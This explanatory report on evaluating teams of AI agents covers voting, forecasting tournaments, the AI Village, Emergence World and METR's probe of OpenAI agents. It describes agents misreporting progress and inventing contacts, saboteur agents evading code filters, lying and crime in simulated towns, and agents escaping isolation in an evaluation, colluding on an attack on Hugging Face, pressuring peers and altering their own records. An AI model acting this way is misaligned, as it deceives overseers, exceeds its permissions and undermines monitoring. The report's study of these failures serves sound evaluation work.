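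Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that researchers gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a civilisation. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the survivors then abandoned most of their ambitious plans. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use a single piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The agents lost time to organising, but it would take a run with five agents, or one, to find out whether the group's size was the cause.

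The same researchers had teams compete in a strategy game, and GPT agents beat Claude agents by six games to one. They thought the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a leader but made decisions democratically. Two equally good teams would produce a score at least this lopsided 12.5 per cent of the time, so the result is only modest evidence that either style of organisation is better.

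### Voting and shared errors

Agents can also combine their work without talking, by voting. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The benefit grows with more voters, because most of them are less likely to be wrong at once. But models often make the same mistakes. The last column of this table assumes that all the agents give the same answer on a random half of the questions, that this answer is right 70 per cent of the time, and that their errors on the other half are independent.

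| Number of voters | All errors independent | Same answer on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 85% |

On questions where every agent gives the same answer, ten extra votes add no information. No number of voters can raise the group above 85 per cent. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and models from different companies also share them. When leading models predicted the results of a football tournament in 2026, they agreed with one another far more often than they were right, and a majority vote did not improve the predictions.

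Voting can make a team less accurate than its best member if the members differ in ability. Suppose one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, with independent errors. Their majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, which is still better than the average member's 70 per cent. Evaluators should therefore compare a team with its best member as well as with a typical one.

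It is fair to compare a group of systems that discuss their answers with a group that only votes. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Smit and colleagues, who found that debates between agents did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking its most common answer. Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. In the maze, Grok 3 had the right information about a cell until its partner persuaded it otherwise.

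Voting also works only when agents produce complete answers that can be compared. In a long task, one agent's mistake becomes the starting point for the next agent's work. If five agents each handle one stage, each stage succeeds 90 per cent of the time and nobody checks the work, the whole task succeeds only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). This may be one reason teams do well on short test questions but badly on sequential tasks.

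### Ten bots against ten forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, most of them built around language models, estimate the probabilities of future events. It also asks ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to predict some of the same events. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team forecast and does the same for the professionals. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

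The bots don't see one another's forecasts, so they are a team only in the sense that their separate forecasts are combined. In the spring 2026 tournament, however, the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, according to Wilson (2026) in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

If an event happens, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

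If the bots put the probability of an event at 80 per cent and the professionals put it at 75 per cent, the bots gain 6.5 points if the event happens. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities that it wouldn't, 20 and 25 per cent, and the bots lose 22.3 points. An average score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for each of these seasons:

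| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −0.26 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcomes about 0.3 per cent less probability than the professionals did, compared with about 18 per cent less in the second quarter of 2025. The summer difference is not statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so either team could still be several points better.

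Pooling forecasts can't explain the improvement since 2025, because Metaculus was already combining forecasts from ten bots then. Better models and better scaffolds are more likely causes. In spring 2026, nine of the ten highest-ranked bot makers outside Metaculus who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4. This probably made the best bots more accurate, but it may also have led them to make the same errors, which would limit the benefit of pooling their forecasts.

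In the spring data, a team of the two highest-ranked bots did better than the top bot alone. Teams of up to about ten did similarly well, and larger ones did worse. Metaculus picked the members by their results on questions that the professionals had not answered, so luck on the questions used for the comparison didn't affect the selection.

In summer the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten. On average, it gave about 11 per cent less probability to what happened than the professionals did. Weak members can lower a team's score because the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If ten good bots put an event at 80 per cent and 20 weaker ones put it at 60, the median is 60, and the good bots' forecasts have no effect.

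In the summer individual rankings, people still held the top four places and six of the top ten. Wilson reports that they held nine of the top ten the previous season. The best single bot therefore ranked no higher than fifth, although the bot team matched the professional team. This doesn't show that bots gain more from pooling than people do, since the professional team's score also depends on pooling.

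A team of bots differs somewhat from a team of models, because many bots already combine several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots query one model five times, and an open-source bot that finished 11th in spring took the median of forecasts from several companies' models. Its maker included Grok because Grok's errors overlapped less with the other models' errors. Ten such bots also use far more computing than one, so a strict comparison with a single bot would let the best bot make ten times as many attempts or do ten times as much research.

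The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some of the best forecasting systems use models from different companies, which investigate separate parts of a question and then debate the answer. A developer could test whether the debate helps by having the same models forecast separately, with the same evidence and amount of computing, and comparing their median forecast with the debated one.

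## Long-running shared environments and unplanned coordination

Metaculus could compare its teams because it had decided in advance what to score. But a forecasting tournament gives bots little opportunity to wander off task, lie about their work or help a rival, so it can't show whether they would. Some evaluators therefore replace fixed games with a shared environment, where they leave agents for weeks or months and afterwards look for behavior that nobody had thought to score. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that some of this behavior takes time to appear, because small tendencies build up as agents reread their own notes and react to one another.

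Such records are easy to over-interpret, because a striking episode shows that a behavior is possible but not that it is common. In a log of 70,000 actions, something that happens once in every 10,000 will turn up about seven times.

### The AI Village

The charity Sage has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as an attempt to find out what would happen in a society of AI agents. The Village began with four models and had 27 by August 2026.

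*How the AI Village works* (2026), by Sage's director, Binksmith, describes a set-up in which each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents talk in a group chat. They work four hours a day, usually on a new goal each week. After about 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with its updated notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them.

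Until August 2025, anyone watching could write in the chat, so some of the agents' ideas came from people. Sage has since closed the chat to viewers, and its staff typically send no more than four steering messages a week. Agents need Sage's permission before they contact strangers.

In 2025, Sage asked four agents to work together to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. They raised $1,984 in a month, according to Sage's site, AI Digest. Newer and much more capable models tried the same task in spring 2026 and raised $510.

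AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists a 29-page campaign site, two videos and two games made by the 2026 agents. But *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that most of their promotion went to other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Tekofsky attributes the fall in donations mainly to a loss of human interest, since most of the 2025 money had come from people following the agents' progress. The models, the audience, the rules on contacting people and the novelty of an AI fundraiser had all changed, so comparing the two totals can't isolate the effect of any one change. Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to laboratory work.

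Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a goal from March 2026 in which 12 agents built a role-playing video game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. A saboteur tried to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out suspects until the next day.

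Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both succeeded on their second attempts. The other agents had built filters that searched new code for egg-related words, and Opus got past them by using a shape instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its sabotage plan in the group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to be a saboteur because the others might vote it out and stop it from working on the game.

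DeepSeek-V3.2 accused GPT-5 of being a saboteur and even claimed to see the word "egg" in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, though GPT-5 was never a saboteur. Counting hidden eggs would not have shown how readily the agents accepted a bad accusation.

The game's results can't be used to rank the models as deceivers, because some models had more opportunities to deceive than others. Five of the six saboteurs whose results Tekofsky lists were Claude models. Neither Gemini 3.1 nor GPT-5.2 ever rolled a 1, but an agent that rolls an ordinary die once a day for five days has a 40 per cent chance of never rolling one.

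### Helping rivals and inventing results

When Sage has told agents to compete, they have often helped one another instead. Binksmith said in the Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* that agents racing to win video games or solve hacking challenges often shared answers. Models from every company helped their rivals in a 2025 contest to sell the most merchandise, according to Sage's *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (2026).

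Agents' behavior has been more mixed in 2026. They have sometimes agreed to collaborate and sometimes competed in earnest, and Sage doesn't yet know what determines which they do. In one contest early in the year, agents set challenges they expected to win. GPT-5.2 took the lead by winning an essay contest and a poetry contest, according to AI Digest's *Challenge each other*.

Sharing answers with a rival may look like a failure to follow instructions or like generosity. The two are hard to tell apart in Sage's contests because Sage does not reward agents for achieving its goals, so an agent that helps a rival loses little except its place in the ranking.

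Some agents have also claimed successes they didn't have or strayed from their tasks. The Hindustan Times reports that Claude Opus 4.1 announced good progress at mahjong solitaire when it had only clicked on tiles that didn't match. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to find a venue for an event, but instead drew up a budget and invented a list of 93 contacts. During a contest to play the most online games, GPT-5 turned to making spreadsheets to track who was winning, but only got as far as formatting the headings.

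Long runs have also revealed errors that arise from an agent's notes. Gemini 3.1 identified some discussion threads where agents were repeating themselves and wrote a note to avoid them. Tekofsky reports that when Gemini later shortened its notes, this sensible reminder became a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse". A one-hour test would probably have missed the error, because Gemini would not have had to shorten its notes.

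### Emergence World

Sage keeps changing the goals, models and rules, so it can't tell how different agents would perform under the same conditions. Emergence AI, a startup that works on autonomous systems, attempted such a comparison with Emergence World.

The company's researchers ran five simulated towns for 15 days in spring 2026. Each town had ten agents in the same ten roles. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and recharging cost credits. To earn credits, they presented their achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved credits. They could also pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the software provided a tool for each.

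The table uses the crime counts in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which cover successful punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Crimes | Days before the town ended | Crimes per day | Survivors (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | ran to the end | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | ran to the end | 46 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | ran to the end | 23 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | about 4 | 46 | 0 |
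| GPT-5 mini | 2 | within 7 | under 1 | 0 |

The Gemini and Grok towns had about the same daily crime rate, but the Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes in total because it lasted longer. GPT-5 mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, so their low count is not evidence of a healthy society.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent, but they publish detailed results for only one "representative" run of each. A single run can show that ten copies of Gemini 3 Flash can all survive while committing hundreds of crimes, but not how often that would happen. The ten agents don't count as ten separate trials, because they react to one another.

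Suppose all four models had the same 50 per cent chance of losing their whole population. With one run each, two extinctions among the four single-model towns would be the most likely result, with a probability of 37.5 per cent. But if each town ran three times, there would be only a 0.4 per cent chance that every model had the same outcome in all three of its runs. The evidence that survival depended on the model therefore comes largely from the runs whose details the company hasn't published.

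The instructions may also have raised the crime counts. The prompt listed punching among the ways to gain influence, although it added that physical violence was criminal. It told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. An agent that played either role faithfully would have more reason to break the rules.

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own town, picked up coercive habits in the mixed one. The news outlet SAN reported that Claude began breaking rules when it noticed other agents doing so to get ahead. But the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed only three violations in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three, threatening a Gemini agent called Flora once and stealing from it twice. Flora had burned Kade's home twice. This looks more like retaliation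 than a gradual change in values, and the agents in the all-Claude town never faced such a provocation.

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the all-Grok town and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. However, only one model played each role in the mixed town, and Grok didn't play the conflict mediator or the resource strategist, both involved in the first fights in the all-Grok town. It would be fairer to compare only the three roles that Grok played in both towns.

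Even agents running on the same model differed greatly. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114, 102 and 3 violations. The paper's figures for individual agents add up to 237 for the whole town, well below the 352 that the company reports elsewhere.

The all-Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 messages, agents claimed to have no credits when the town's ledger showed they had some. There were fewer separate lies than that, because a claim sent to five agents counted as five messages.

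The company chose the scenario, the measures and which runs to publish, and it ends its write-up by arguing that autonomous systems need formally verified safeguards. It has also released its prompts and logs, so other researchers can check the results and repeat the study, and it says it makes no causal claims about the models.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

In the Village and in Emergence World, the organisers wanted the agents to interact. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, but many of them found a way to cooperate. Nobody had planned this cooperation, unlike the Southampton programs' collusion in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament. The independent evaluator METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200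 participants among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the participants joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to others, and some of those agents delegated parts of their own work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinator. Some agents also risked ruining their own results by running experiments to get information that might help the group.

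Self-interest explains part of this. The agents all needed a passing score, so a solution that one found could help many. Most of the agents that started cooperating had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they had little to lose by taking risks. But self-interest doesn't explain why an agent would risk a result it could still have achieved.

Pressure from other agents may have contributed. METR found that some agents looked for others that had little of their computing budget left and urged them to take risks. The agents that received these requests may have treated them much like instructions from a user.

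Another possible cause is training that rewards a group for its total score. Suppose five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one can give up its own chance of passing by running an experiment that raises each of the others' chances to 30 per cent. The expected number of passes rises from 0.5 to 1.2, so training on the group's total would reward the sacrifice. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, but METR's investigation did not cover that training. It isn't known whether OpenAI rewarded whole groups.

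The models may also have imitated people. They learned from human writing, which often describes strangers joining forces and making sacrifices for a team. Models from several companies helped their rivals in the Village, which offers some support for this explanation. But those companies also train their models to be helpful, so imitation, this training, or both could explain the behavior.

Researchers could test these explanations by replaying the moment an agent decided to take a risk. If it still took the risk when nobody asked it to, pressure wouldn't be necessary to explain the decision. If it agreed to a request even when told that the experiment would help nobody, obedience would be a better explanation than concern for the group. To test the effect of training, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its own score and the other for the group's.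 If the model already made such sacrifices in simple scenarios before any training with rewards, imitation would be a more plausible explanation.

The existing evidence is mixed, since some agents volunteered while others gave in to pressure. About 95 per cent of the participants ran on an unreleased research model that METR could not query, so only OpenAI could run these tests on the model itself.

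### Lessons for evaluators

Evaluators who rely on isolation need to test it, and retest it after every repair. In early July, OpenAI paused some evaluations to fix a weakness that agents had exploited in June. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. A simple check is to give one agent a harmless, unique piece of information and see whether any of the others can find it.

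A failure of isolation also makes results less reliable, even if no agent cheats. If the results of 100 runs have an average correlation of 0.1 with one another, they provide only as much information about the average as 9 independent runs:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2

Unsolvable tasks are another avoidable risk. In the July case, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, though they didn't design them to be unsolvable. METR concluded that such tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. Evaluators can require a working solution before they include a task. If they can't be sure that a task is solvable, they can let agents report that it isn't and give credit for a correct report.

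Sage has also set its agents goals that it considers impossible, such as reducing global poverty and suffering, and has not seen them resort to desperate measures. Its agents have an address where they can ask for help, which OpenAI's agents lacked. But Sage also doesn't reward its agents for success, so the comparison can't show how much the address matters.

Evaluators should examine the group as well as each run. One run's record might show an agent damaging its own chances for no obvious reason, while the request that prompted it and the agents that benefited appear in other records. METR had to trace messages between their writers and readers to reconstruct what had happened. Lists of the ways teams fail are of limited use here, because a team working smoothly towards the wrong goal may show none of those failures.

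Agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for this work. Some agents in the July case had altered small parts of their records. METR had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though about 5 per cent of the participants also ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and expects that some of its errors remain undetected. Sage also uses a language model to write its timeline summaries, and warns that they may be inaccurate.

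It is safer to check what agents say against records they can't change. In Emergence World, a language model flagged 81 actions as deceptive, and the researchers checked them against the ledger and the activity logs. They confirmed 39 as deception, classed 11 as part of experiments the agents had declared, and could not verify 17. The other 14 were not deception, and some of them were accurate reports of another agent's theft or arson.
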